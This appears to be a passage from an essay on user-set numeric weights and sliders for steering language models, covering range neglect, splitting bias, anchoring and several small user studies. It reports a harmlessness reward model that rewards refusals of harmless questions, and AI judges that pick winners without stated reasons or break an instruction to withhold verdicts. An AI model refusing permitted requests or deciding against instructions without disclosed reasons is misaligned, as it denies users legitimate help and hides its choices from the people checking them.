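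The reward models can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues found that one of their harmlessness models gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model, which they had not used in training, penalized the same refusals. A user who turned up harmlessness in a system trained with the first model would get more of whatever that model rewards, including these refusals.

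Labels can also hide other attributes. In MAESTRO's prompts, the description of humor includes brief, casual answers, while the description of helpfulness includes thorough, detailed ones. A user who moves weight from helpfulness to humor is therefore also asking for shorter answers.

### Weights and intensity settings

In December 2025, Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that ChatGPT's personality controls let users adjust four characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Users could set each one to more, less or default.

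These settings control how strongly an answer displays a trait, whereas a weight controls how much of one attribute the system should give up to get more of another. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a less enthusiastic answer as one that has the same length and completeness but sounds calmer and more objective, so the aim is to change one trait and hold the others fixed.

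A user can turn up all four characteristics at once, but can't raise every weight when the weights must sum to one. The user can also choose "more" for warmth without deciding whether warmth matters more than accuracy. The evidence on importance weights therefore has little direct bearing on these settings, although the word "default" could still act as an anchor.

Intensity settings still involve trade-offs. If a warmer answer turns out to be longer or less frank, a user who chose "more" warmth hasn't specified how much added length or lost frankness to accept. The developer and the model's training determine that instead.

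### How an update can change what 70/30 means

The rest of this analysis is inference. It applies findings about how people weight the features of apartments, cars and environmental plans to a hypothetical control panel for a language model.

A panel that reads "helpfulness 70, brevity 30" doesn't show how far either attribute can move. In some cases, they can hardly move. When Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on one pair of measures for summaries, the model wrote nearly identical summaries at every setting, because the two measures were almost unrelated and left little to trade off. In other cases, a small change in the weights might have a large effect. Lee and colleagues cite 1997 work by Das and Dennis showing that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced results.

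The range can also change without the user knowing. Take the earlier example of answers between 1,000 and 100 words, where one point of helpfulness is worth 210 words at 70/30, and suppose that the system scores brevity on a scale between those two lengths. The developer then releases an update that never writes more than 550 words and rescales brevity to match. The reachable range of brevity has halved from 900 words to 450, but the panel still says 70/30. One point of helpfulness is now worth:

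(0.7 / 10) ÷ (0.3 / 450) = 105 words

The same setting makes the user appear willing to give up twice as much helpfulness for each word saved. This can change which answer the system prefers, for example when choosing between a 400-word answer that scores 8 for helpfulness and a 250-word answer that scores 7.

| | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update, 70/30 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
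| After the update, 70/30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| After the update, 82/18 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The longer answer adds one point of helpfulness for 150 extra words, so it is the better choice when a point is worth 210 words but not when it is worth 105. To keep the old trade-off rate, the user would have to change the setting to about 82/18. People adjust their weights too little even when they can see the new range, and nobody has told this user that the range has changed.

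The example assumes that the developer rescales brevity to the range the model can reach, which not every system does. MOC does something similar by measuring scores in standard deviations, since each raw point counts for more when the scores are less spread out. MAESTRO, however, trains on raw scores. If its developer kept the same reward models through an update, 70/30 would still set the same trade-off rate between their scores. The full range of brevity would be worth half as much as before, so the user might notice that the brevity control had become weaker.

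Raw scores create a different problem when the developer replaces a reward model. If the new model's brevity scores are twice as spread out as the old one's, a weight of 30 has twice the effect. Either way, a user would need to know the trade-off rate as well as the weights to tell whether the setting still meant the same thing.

### How the layout could change the weights

Imagine a panel with one control for helpfulness and separate controls for harmlessness, honesty and privacy. This invites splitting bias. Suppose a user would, on reflection, give helpfulness 0.60 and the other three attributes 0.40 between them. The earlier formula for anchoring on equal weights, with the same illustrative value of 0.4, gives these stated weights:

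| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, honesty and privacy together |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Panel with two controls | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Panel with four controls | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The layout with four controls makes a user who puts helpfulness first appear to put it second. As with the tenant's commute, the developer couldn't tell from the settings alone whether the extra weight was an error or reflected a concern the user had overlooked.

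Separate controls can also cause double counting, even if the user sets the weights perfectly. A refusal to look up a stranger's home address might score well on both harmlessness and privacy. If the two reward models respond to the same feature of the answer, a weighted total counts that feature twice. To avoid this, a developer would have to check how much the reward models overlap.

The starting position of each slider may also affect the weights users set. Suppose two sliders start at 50 and a user wants 80 and 20. With the same illustrative pull toward the starting point, the user stops at 68 and 32, a ratio of about two to one instead of four to one. If the developer had started the sliders at 70 and 30, the user would stop at 76 and 24. A developer's choice of defaults could therefore shift many users' settings in the same direction, even among users who adjust the sliders.

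When a panel's sliders must sum to 100, changing one weight also changes others. If four sliders start at 25 and the user raises helpfulness to 40, the software has to take 15 points from the others, perhaps by lowering each to 20. The system then receives four new weights, three of which the user may not have thought about. Separate sliders avoid this, but they replace point allocation with direct rating, so two panels with the same labels could record different preferences for the same person.

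A developer could instead show the user pairs of answers and infer the weights from their choices. These weights might favour the user's most important attribute more than the slider settings do, because of the prominence effect.

### Letting the question set the weights

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) remove the need for users to set weights by using a small additional model to predict suitable weights for each question. They justify this by claiming that users "often struggle to determine the optimal preference combination", for example when asking for advice on a sensitive political topic, where they would have to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments on stated weights make this claim plausible, but the paper cites no research for it and presents no data from users.

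The additional model learns from existing collections of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Reward models score each preferred answer on every attribute, and a formula turns the scores into weights:

weight of k = exp(scoreₖ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(scoreⱼ/τ)

If τ is 1, a preferred answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness produces weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The reasoning is that people preferred the answer because it balanced the two well, so its scores show what the balance should be.

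But an answer can score highly on an attribute that had nothing to do with why someone preferred it. Suppose the rejected answer also scored 2 for helpfulness but 0 for harmlessness. Of the two attributes, only harmlessness can explain the choice. The formula still gives helpfulness nearly three times as much weight because it doesn't use the rejected answer's scores.

The weights also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model's scale. Reward models of the kind Liu and colleagues describe learn only from differences between the scores of two answers. Adding one point to every harmlessness score would leave those differences unchanged but, in this example, would change the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.50 and 0.50.

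Predicting weights for each question gave better results than using equal weights for every question. The win rate rose from 41 to 47 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, where the language model GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a reference model, and from 44 to 64 per cent on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. These results suggest that the best weights vary with the question. The experiment didn't include user-set weights, so it doesn't show that predicted weights are better than those.

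The predicted weights depend only on the question, so two people who ask the same thing get the same weights, even if one wants blunt advice and the other wants caution. Liu and colleagues also propose using the predicted weights as defaults for people who haven't stated a preference. Users could still choose different weights, though the defaults could anchor their choices, as any default could.

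## What user studies of AI preference controls show

Liu and colleagues claimed that people struggle to choose weights but presented no user data to support this. Several small studies from 2026 gave people sliders and similar controls for a language model. Most of these controls are intensity settings, not weights, so studies of them test only part of what setting weights involves.

### Prompting, a slider, calibration and inference

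In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) compared four ways for users to tell a chatbot their preferences. Fourteen people in the United States and Canada used the chatbot to find gifts, plan a holiday, pick restaurants and choose recipes, with a different interface for each task. Each task involved one preference, such as budget or luxury for the gifts. Before starting, participants rated these preferences from 1 to 10.

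With the first interface, people typed what they wanted. The second added a slider from −100 (budget) to 100 (luxury) that they could move at any time. The third began with a calibration step. People compared two answers written at different settings, and the software moved the settings toward those of the answer they preferred. This was repeated two or three times, until the answers seemed about equally good. The fourth interface inferred a setting from the conversation, so a complaint that something was too expensive moved it toward budget.

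The researchers measured how luxurious the chatbot's replies were by comparing them with online reviews of cheap and expensive businesses, and measured the other preferences the same way. They also compared the settings with people's own ratings.

| Interface | Correlation of replies with self-rated preference | Setting on the correct side | Average error of setting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
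| Prompting | 0.11 | – | – |
| Slider | 0.46 | 86% | 27.8 |
| Calibration | 0.59 | 86% | 41.4 |
| Inference | 0.26 | 57% | 50.1 |

The correlations for the slider and calibration were highly statistically significant, while those for prompting and inference were not significant. With only 14 people, a correlation of 0.46 would not be significant, so the significance test seems to have counted every reply separately. Replies in one conversation come from the same person and task, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent replies.

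Calibration produced the closest match, but probably not because it found the right settings. Its settings had almost no correlation with the replies (0.04) and were further from people's ratings than the slider settings were. One participant's calibration ended at −75, near the budget end, but the participant then kept asking for more luxurious options. These typed requests seem to have corrected the setting. That makes it odd that typed requests alone did so badly, and is another reason not to read much into the differences between the interfaces.

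The slider settings were off by an average of 27.8 points, or about one and a quarter steps on the 10-point rating scale. About two of the 14 people first set the slider on the opposite side from their own rating. This may mean little, because the rating scale has no midpoint. Someone with no preference has to answer 5 or 6, so a small movement of the slider can count as a contradiction.

This slider sets a position between budget and luxury, so someone who chooses 60 hasn't said how much atmosphere or convenience they would give up for more luxury. Bo and colleagues also had people adjust only one preference at a time, so nobody had to trade one off against another.

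On average, people rated the four interfaces about equally for satisfaction, control and how likely they would be to use them again, but individuals had strong preferences. Six people gave their highest rating for likely use to the slider, five to inference and three to calibration. Nobody favoured prompting alone, but the study tested a weak version of it, since people got no help writing prompts and the chatbot ran on a small model from 2024.

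### Finding the ends of a slider

A number between −100 and 100 means little to someone who doesn't know how the chatbot behaves at either extreme. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a system that turns words in a user's prompt into controls. In a request for a funny blog post, for example, "funny" can become a seven-step slider that ranges from no effect to three times the word's normal effect.

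Twelve people who used language models every day tried to reproduce texts written by the researchers, once with these controls and once with ordinary prompts. Each text had four required features, such as a formal tone. People achieved an average of 3.61 features with the controls and 3.31 without them. Because the researchers supplied the targets, this shows that the controls helped people reach a known goal, but not that people would choose good settings for their own goals.

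Eleven of the 12 participants preferred sliders for traits that vary by degree, such as warmth and formality. Typed instructions were often too imprecise for these adjustments. One participant wanted to cut a text to half its length, but the result was a fifth of the original length.

Another participant said that for a trait like "professional", they had to "test the maximum first to find where the boundary is" before the settings in between meant anything. This is one person's remark about the strength of a trait, but it fits the experiments on importance weights, in which people gave numbers without a definite range in mind.

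Someone setting weights could do the same. Putting all the weight on brevity would produce roughly the shortest answer the system can give, and putting it all on helpfulness would probably produce one of the longest. These two tries would show the range of lengths for that question, though the range might differ for the next one. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing example answers at each end of a slider so that users don't have to test the extremes themselves.

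People using a voice assistant also learned the range by trying out settings. In *RESPOND*, Lee, Andrist and colleagues (2026) gave six people two sliders from 0 to 1. One controlled how often the assistant made listening noises such as "mm-hmm", and the other how readily it started talking. Three people set the second slider close to 0.2, and some participants complained that higher settings made the assistant pushy. The researchers call the study underpowered. They set the scale by ranking speakers in a large collection of video calls, so 0.2 means talking about as much as someone at the 20th percentile. Telling users this would give the number a meaning that doesn't depend on the answers in front of them, as a global scale does.

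Even if users know what the ends of a slider mean, they also need the steps between them to be reliable. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) reports a study in which 16 people asked about unfamiliar scientific topics and used a slider to choose among five levels of complexity. The model had written each level for a different audience, from college students to senior researchers. Thirteen participants valued the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six said neighbouring levels, such as 4 and 5, felt much the same.

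A larger test without users supported their complaint. Panigrahi and August had language models write all five levels for 98 scientific questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at controlling jargon, increased it at every step for only 46 per cent of the questions, and increased the amount of information at every step for 33 per cent. Between levels 4 and 5, it increased jargon 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The models all came out in the second half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

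The slider also combined several qualities. When they wanted a simpler answer, all 16 participants wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. Someone who wants plain words and every detail can't get both from a single slider, because the model determines how much each quality changes. Three separate controls would solve that problem, but they could introduce a splitting bias if they set weights instead of levels.

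Seeing a control's effects can help people notice such conflicts. Zhang and colleagues built a system that highlights the words in an answer that each control has affected. One participant realised from the highlights that their instructions to emphasize contributions and to stay factually accurate conflicted. The participant could change the strength of either instruction with a slider, but was never asked how much accuracy to give up for emphasis.

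### Sliders for overlooked preferences

Bond and colleagues found that people overlook about half of their relevant objectives until they see them on a list. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) reports a similar result for writing style. For each writing request, the system has a model produce 30 versions, finds the main ways they differ, and makes labelled sliders for up to three of these, with sample text for each end.

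Sixteen people revised texts both with these sliders and by typing instructions. All agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to change, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One person had wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but hadn't known how to put it, and recognized the idea in a slider labelled "Dissonance".

A slider can also create a preference that the user didn't have before. Bond and colleagues checked for this by including an irrelevant objective, which people rated low. Mallavarapu and Gu didn't include an irrelevant slider, so we can't tell from their results whether users recognized preferences they already had or picked them up from the sliders.

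The sliders made revising easier. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating for effort fell from 6 with typed instructions to 2 with sliders, and the average time per task fell from 5.7 minutes to 3.2. People considered the results equally successful. But they split eight to eight on which interface they would rather use for their own writing, and nine to seven on which gave them more control. Those who preferred typing liked being able to explain exactly what they meant. People in the slider condition were asked to rely on the sliders, although the full system also accepts typed instructions, and several wanted to use both.

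People also doubted that each slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5, barely above neutral. If a slider for enthusiasm also makes a message longer, the user makes a trade-off they did not choose.

Some of the labels also seem to overlap. For a description of a night market, the sliders were "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere", which could all be parts of the same quality. The system drops a slider as a duplicate only if its label shares at least four consecutive letters with another label, so it doesn't catch synonyms. The overlap does little harm while each slider works independently, but it would make splitting bias likely if a developer used the same labels for weights that sum to 100.

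### Weights from past ratings

A developer can infer weights from people's judgments of whole answers instead of asking them for numbers. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, using MultiPref, an existing collection of human ratings of AI answers. Raters had compared pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and said which answer they preferred overall.

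For each of 80 raters, the researchers took up to four early comparisons in which each answer was better on at least one criterion. Suppose a rater preferred an answer that was much more helpful (+1) but slightly less truthful (−0.5), with no difference in harmlessness. In the additive model, that choice requires:

w(helpfulness) > 0.5 × w(truthfulness)

The researchers kept every set of weights that fitted the rater's choices, as robust ordinal regression does. For each later pair, they named a winner only if it won under every remaining set of weights. The table shows the results for different maximum numbers of comparisons per rater. Its last two columns cover only the newly decided pairs on which the rater had a clear overall preference.

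| Maximum comparisons per rater | Comparisons used, all raters | Raters with no consistent weights | New decisions checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0 | 61 | 5 (8%) |
| 2 | 117 | 1 | 89 | 12 (13%) |
| 4 | 180 | 2 | 106 | 16 (15%) |
| 8 | 225 | 4 | 95 | 16 (17%) |

Each rater made up to four comparisons, and for 78 of the 80 raters, at least one set of weights was consistent with all their choices. This is weak evidence that people judge answers by a weighted total, because the 180 comparisons average just over two per rater. Some set of weights can always explain a single choice of this kind, and two choices rarely contradict each other.

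The 16 errors in 106 decisions, a rate of 15 per cent, are more informative. That is much better than guessing, but the rate was only 0.7 per cent for pairs in which one answer dominated the other. Using more comparisons did not make the new decisions more accurate, although the numbers are too small to show that it made them worse. Some errors may be unavoidable, because raters might not repeat their own judgments in close cases.

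The rating scale may also have contributed. It has only five steps, so a rater could choose "much more helpful" for a modest difference in one pair and an enormous one in another. Weights that fit the first pair would then give the wrong trade-off in the second, even if the rater's preferences hadn't changed.

The result of applying weights also depends heavily on the scores being weighted, as a separate test by Pan and colleagues shows. They used 2,707 pairs in which one answer dominated the other, so no trade-off was necessary. When they used a rater's own scores for the criteria, the result disagreed with that rater's overall preference 0.6 per cent of the time. When they used the average scores of the other three raters, it disagreed 28.8 per cent of the time. A user could therefore set perfect weights and still get the wrong answers from a system whose reward models score helpfulness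 differently than the user would.

### Trade-offs that AI judges leave unstated

Developers often use language models to judge answers against a list of criteria without saying what to do when the criteria conflict. To test what the models do then, Pan and colleagues created pairs of short answers that passed or failed on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 200 of these pairs, each answer passed a criterion that the other failed.

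The language model GPT-6.1 Sol judged each of these pairs twice, once with the answers in each order. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those 176 it stated no rule or priority that would justify the choice. Its own scores for the criteria showed a conflict every time, so it had not overlooked the conflicts. When the instructions told it to withhold a verdict if the criteria conflicted, it never named a winner.

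The instructions and the response format changed together, so the format may account for part of the difference. The 44 per cent figure also doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the pairs to conflict. Naming a winner isn't always a mistake, since most people would put a correct answer ahead of one that merely used a required word. But when a model's priorities are unstated, nobody can check whether they match the user's.

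Pan and colleagues gave six smaller models the results for each criterion, without the answers, and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted and not to go by the majority. With reasoning switched off, the models still picked winners in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria. In a similar test with reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

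Going by the majority gives every criterion the same weight, so the result depends on how finely the developer divides the criteria. Suppose one answer is more accurate and more complete, while the other has a better style. The first wins by two criteria to one. If the developer replaces style with brevity, tone and layout, and the second answer is better on all three, the second wins by three to two.

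### An experiment on range and splitting

None of these studies changed a quality's range or divided a quality into parts and then asked users for new weights. A direct test could use a fixed pool of answers to each question. Software would score every answer for helpfulness and brevity, apply the user's weights, and show the answer with the highest total. The weights would then work exactly as in the additive formula, so researchers couldn't mistake a fault in steering the model for a fault in the weights.

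To test the effect of range, each participant would set weights for two pools of answers, in random order. Answers would run from 100 to 1,000 words in the wider pool and from 100 to 550 in the narrower one, with the same range of helpfulness in both. As in the earlier example of an update, someone who chose 70/30 for the wider pool should choose about 82/18 for the narrower one. Someone who moved only to 76/24 would have a range sensitivity index of about 0.5.

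Half the participants would read the shortest and longest answers before setting any weights, and the other half would see only the words "helpfulness" and "brevity". If showing the ends of a scale helps, the participants who read the answers should have an index closer to 1. A separate group would set weights twice for the same pool, to measure how much people's weights vary when nothing has changed.

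The 82/18 split is right only if cutting a word is worth the same at any length. Many people would probably gain more from cutting 1,000 words to 550 than from cutting 550 to 100, in which case the weight on brevity should be below 18. The researchers could estimate the difference by having participants choose between two answers that differ in length and helpfulness. They should use the same pairs of answers with both pools, because the range of options can affect choices as well as stated weights.

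To test for splitting, the researchers would give some people a single control for tone and others separate controls for warmth, humour and formality. Both groups would also have controls for accuracy and brevity. The three tone controls together would have to cover the same range as the single one. People with three would then weight tone again as a whole. As with the tenant's commute, this would help show how much of any difference came from the separate controls usefully reminding people of what matters to them, and how much came from the layout.

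Some days later, the software would use the different sets of weights to choose answers to new questions. Participants would read the answers and say which they preferred, without knowing how each was chosen. This would test whether correcting the weights gives people answers they like better.

Such an experiment would need far more than 16 people. If individual indices had a standard deviation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the researchers would need about 63 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between average indices of 0.3 and 0.6. The true spread could be wider, since people in the early experiments tended to adjust either fully or not at all.

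A simpler first study could compare people's choices on the original complexity slider and on one with a wider range. Panigrahi and August also had models write texts for a wider range of audiences, from children to experts, but didn't test these with users. Someone who wants a text suited to a new doctoral student should choose level 2 on the original slider and a higher level on the wider one. If people chose the same number on both, they would be responding to the number more than to the text. The study would show whether users notice when the scale behind a control has changed, though it wouldn't measure a trade-off between two qualities.

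## Whether users should set numeric weights on AI behavior

The findings on stated weights suggest an argument against asking users for them:

1. The weights people state are biased in known ways.
2. The same biases affect the weights people set on AI systems.
3. Biased weights lead to answers that users like less.
4. Developers have a better way to learn how users want qualities traded off.
5. Therefore, AI systems should not ask users for numeric weights.

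The conclusion depends on every premise. For example, if stated weights were biased but every alternative did worse, developers should improve the question instead of dropping it.

### How much harm the biases do

The claim that stated weights are biased has the most evidence, but the size of the bias depends heavily on how the question is asked. Fischer found that people neglected the range far less when they answered swing and trade-off questions than when they rated importance directly. Stated weights also predicted later choices between homes almost as well as inferred weights did, as long as the range stayed the same. The evidence therefore counts against a panel that shows only "helpfulness 70, brevity 30", but much less against one that also shows the range each number covers.

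It is harder to show that biased weights lead to answers users like less. A language model can write answers of almost any length and tone, so its best answers may form a smooth front, where small errors in the weights make answers only slightly worse. The loss also depends on what users would get otherwise, usually the developer's default.

Suppose the default is equal weights and the best answers lie on the quarter circle used earlier. A user with true weights of 0.8 and 0.2 who states 0.65 and 0.35 loses 3 per cent, instead of 14 per cent under the default. A user whose true weights are equal but who also states 0.65 and 0.35 loses 4 per cent, instead of nothing under the default. Letting users set weights can therefore help people with unusual preferences even when the weights they state are biased, though it can cause a small loss for people the default already suits.

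Ignoring a large change in range can do far more harm than this. But none of the user studies compared answers chosen using people's own weights with answers chosen using corrected weights, so the size of the harm in practice is unknown.

### Searching instead of stating a weight

Biases in stated weights may not carry over to AI controls, because people can use a control without stating a weight. They can move a slider, read the new answer and move the slider again until they get an answer they like. If a brevity setting of 30 gives an answer that is too long and 60 gives one that is too short, the user can try 45 without knowing what 45 means. If an update changes the range, the user will see different answers and can readjust the slider.

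Participants in Mallavarapu and Gu's study used sliders this way, moving them two to seven times per text and waiting about 15 seconds on average for each new version. Thirteen of the 16 used a view that highlighted what had changed. Those sliders controlled the strength of a style, but users could search with weights in the same way.

Finding good weights by trial and error gets harder with each added control. If weights move in steps of 10 and must sum to 100, two qualities have 11 possible settings, three have 66 and four have 286. At 15 seconds each, trying all the settings for four qualities would take more than an hour. Few users would search that thoroughly, so with several controls, most would have to rely partly on their idea of what the numbers mean.

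The starting point may also affect which solution people choose. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) cites a 1997 review by Korhonen and Wallenius of how people explore solutions step by step. People often stopped after only a few steps, perhaps because they were satisfied or tired, and their choice could depend on where they started and the path they took. A user who starts at 50/50 and stops at the first acceptable answer may never see a better one.

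### When users can't see the trade-off

Searching for a good setting works only if the answers the user sees show the setting's consequences. Suppose an assistant that manages files has a control that balances speed against caution, and the balance matters in one request out of 500. A user who tests the control on 20 ordinary requests has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it matter at least once.

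Delayed consequences cause a similar problem. A student might set a tutoring system to give full solutions instead of hints because each solution is clear and saves time. If hints would have taught the student more, moving the slider and reading another solution won't reveal it, and the student may find out only in an exam weeks later.

Saved settings are a more common problem. A user might find a good balance for one email and then apply it to every later conversation. Zhang and colleagues caution that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" depend on context, and that their sliders don't represent the same thing everywhere. A setting that suits a birthday message may not suit a complaint to a landlord. The saved number then determines trade-offs the user has never looked at, so it works like a stated weight even though the user found it by searching.

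A developer could partly fix this by showing users how a setting changes the responses to several different questions before they save it. That would help with variation between ordinary conversations, but it would catch rare cases only if the developer deliberately included them.

### The alternatives need weights too

The argument also holds only if there is a better option than asking users for numbers. The obvious alternative is to infer weights from choices, but careless choices and the prominence effect can distort those weights too.

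Users may also find inferred weights harder to challenge. A user who sees a brevity weight of 60 can change it to 40, but may not know about a weight that the chatbot has inferred from past choices. Even if the software displays the inferred weight, the user may not be able to tell which choices produced it. For example, a user might pick short answers on a phone during the day and want long ones at a desk in the evening. Unless the software records the device, it will probably infer a moderate preference for brevity that fits neither situation.

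A developer could make inferred weights easier to challenge by listing the past choices behind them and letting users delete any that don't represent what they want. Reviewing these choices would take more effort than moving a slider.

Even if users set no numbers and the system infers no weights, a chatbot still has to write an answer of some length, and its training determines how much completeness it gives up for brevity. Pan and colleagues found that an AI judge often picked a winner between conflicting answers without stating any priority that would justify the choice. A numeric control at least lets the user see that there is a trade-off to make.

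### Turning plain-language requests into weights

Users can also describe what they want in ordinary words and let a language model choose the numbers. ParetoChat does this for planning problems, such as assigning delivery orders to couriers. The language model converts the user's request into weights, targets, limits or strict priorities, and separate optimization software finds a solution. The user can then ask for something faster, cheaper or "between" two earlier solutions.

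The range problem can remain after this conversion, as an example in the paper shows. A user asks for a delivery plan that balances cost and time equally, and ParetoChat gives each a weight of 0.5. The software rescales both objectives to the range of the 14 available plans, which cost €5,000 to €101,000 and take 30 to 50 minutes per order. Equal weights therefore make a minute worth €4,800, and the software selects a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes.

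Now suppose the list leaves out the two plans that cost €100,000 or more. The ranges shrink to €20,000 and 16 minutes, and the same weights make a minute worth only €1,250. The software would select a plan that costs €6,000 and takes 38 minutes. The user's request and the weights haven't changed, and the user never wanted either of the missing plans.

Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a language model in place of human users. The software scored each solution with a formula hidden from both the model and ParetoChat. The model saw the score of each solution it received and used the scores to decide what to request next. Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two older methods, one in which the user sets target levels and another in which the user chooses which objectives to improve and which to allow to worsen.

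The simulated user examined five to seven solutions on average with ParetoChat, compared with nine to 25 with the other methods. ParetoChat's final solutions were sometimes as good as those from the other methods when the hidden formula was a weighted total, but they were the furthest from the best solution on all four types of problem when it was a curved function. The average shortfalls were still small, between 0.7 and 3.4 per cent of the difference between the best and worst efficient solutions.

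These tests probably make the conversation look easier than it would be with people. A real user doesn't see an exact score for every solution. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both wrote and interpreted the requests, which may have made misunderstandings rarer.

Misunderstandings still occurred when Ceyhan applied ParetoChat to past orders at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. In one session, the user asked for the solution with the least delivery delay. ParetoChat put a weight of 0.8 on delay, which gave a total delay of 288 minutes. When the user then asked for the minimum achievable delay, ParetoChat returned the same solution. After the user repeated the request, ParetoChat raised the weight to 0.9, which cut the delay to 285 minutes but added 35 minutes to the couriers' travel time to pickups. ParetoChat gave delay strict priority only after the user asked for the "lexicographic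 method", the technical name for ranking objectives in strict order.

In a session about another city, ParetoChat had immediately turned almost the same request into a strict priority. How a language model interprets a request can therefore cause a kind of procedure dependence, in which similar words lead to different trade-offs. ParetoChat shows users the settings it has chosen so that they can correct them, but in this case the user needed to know a technical term to do so.

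### Choosing from a long list

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods of using written priorities to pick one option from a long list. In LISTEN-U, a language model turns the priorities into weights, software finds the highest-scoring option, and the model revises the weights after looking at that option. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a favourite from each of several random batches of options and then chooses among the favourites, without using weights.

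The people who took part in this evaluation did not use the system. For each task, one experienced person wrote down their priorities and ranked between 11 and 16 of the best options. The tasks involved two sets of flights, 77 headphones and 4,938 university exam schedules. The researchers then checked how highly that person had ranked each method's choice. Both methods tended to do better than simple alternatives such as equal weights.

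For comparison, other people read the same priorities and produced four rankings of their own. Some of their top choices were excellent, but many were not on the first person's list. The written priorities may not have included enough detail about the trade-offs, or people may have missed good options among hundreds. Four rankings are too few to distinguish these explanations.

LISTEN-U did best when many different sets of weights led to options on the expert's list. When Jovine and colleagues removed the headphone shopper's firm requirements, including a strict budget, from the priorities, LISTEN-U's choices improved, while LISTEN-T did about equally well with or without them. A strict budget is hard to express as a weight because no amount of battery life makes up for going over it.

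The weights can also count the same thing twice. The exam schedule attributes include the number of students with three exams in a row, as well as the two types of case that make up this number. Back-to-back exams appear in the same way. A language model that gave each attribute its own weight would have to allow for the overlap, just as a person would.

### AI stand-ins for the user

A developer could even have a language model play the user and supply the preferences. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested this on two healthcare problems in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, using ratings for one and choices for the other.

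Three AI agents played the roles of intake staff, a provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. They rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. When the description of the clinic showed longer waits, the agents raised their ratings for waiting time by 0.5 to 0.7 points on average.

The agents also began with different priorities. In all 12 combinations of role and clinic condition, the agent gave its own role's main concern more weight than the other agents did. After three rounds of exchanging scores, this difference was clear in only three combinations and had reversed in six. When the agents also exchanged arguments, the difference was clear in one and had reversed in three. Averaging the scores by formula kept all 12 differences, but it was bound to, because it moves the scores toward the middle without changing their order.

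The range problem also remained. After discussing a clinic with high overtime, the agents gave waiting an average weight of 0.405 and overtime 0.418. The researchers measured waiting on a scale of 120 minutes and overtime on a scale of 60, so a minute of overtime counted about twice as much as a minute of waiting. These weights led to a schedule with 50 minutes of waiting and six of overtime. If the waiting scale had also been 60 minutes, the same weights would have led to 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime.

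Agents chose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in waiting time and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an agent that chose only by outcomes would pick the first option about half the time. The smaller of two models picked the first option in 85 to 90 per cent of the test comparisons, depending on its role, and the larger model in 69 to 82 per cent.

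The smaller model sometimes chose an option that was worse on both waiting and opening hours, and each time the better option was presented second. Knowing the outcomes clearly improved predictions of the choices in only two of the six combinations of two models and three roles. In the other four, the inferred weights may be weak evidence of any trade-off between waiting and opening hours.

These results don't show whether ratings or choices work better for AI agents, because Boresta and colleagues used each method on a different problem and with different models. The models were also fairly small, so stronger ones might be less sensitive to order. The researchers didn't compare the agents' answers with those of patients or staff, and even a perfectly consistent agent could express different preferences from those of the person it represents.

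### Comparing the designs

Each design asks something different of the user and leaves different errors.

| Design | What the user does | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with visible ranges and sample answers at both ends | Reads two extreme answers and compares the value of the improvements between them | Too little adjustment to the range, anchoring on the starting position, splitting bias |
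| Choices between paired answers | Reads several pairs and picks one answer from each | Too much weight on the most prominent quality, careless choices, a wrong model of how the user chooses |
| Ranks or intervals | Puts the qualities in order, or gives a lowest and highest weight for each | Neglect of the range, splitting bias, no clear winner |
| Plain-language requests turned into weights | Describes what they want and corrects the result | Misinterpretation, hidden ranges, dependence on the starting point |

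Comparing paired answers takes the most reading. Ten pairs of 400-word answers come to 8,000 words, which is a lot for someone who wants shorter answers. Ranking takes the least effort, but with only two qualities it shows only which weight is above one half. Describing preferences in plain language is also easy, and it lets people state firm requirements that they can't set with a slider, but they have to notice when the software has misunderstood.

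Developers can combine these designs. For example, software could turn a request into an initial setting, show sample answers from settings above and below it, and state the trade-off rate in ordinary units.

### One user, brevity and completeness

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their rights as a tenant. They are willing to read 60 more words for each additional relevant point, and every point matters equally to them. The chatbot has four possible answers. The value of each answer to this user, measured in words of reading, is 60 times the number of relevant points minus the answer's length.

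| Length | Relevant points | Value to this user | Wins when a point is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 4 | 140 | under 33 words |
| 200 words | 7 | 220 | 33 to 75 words |
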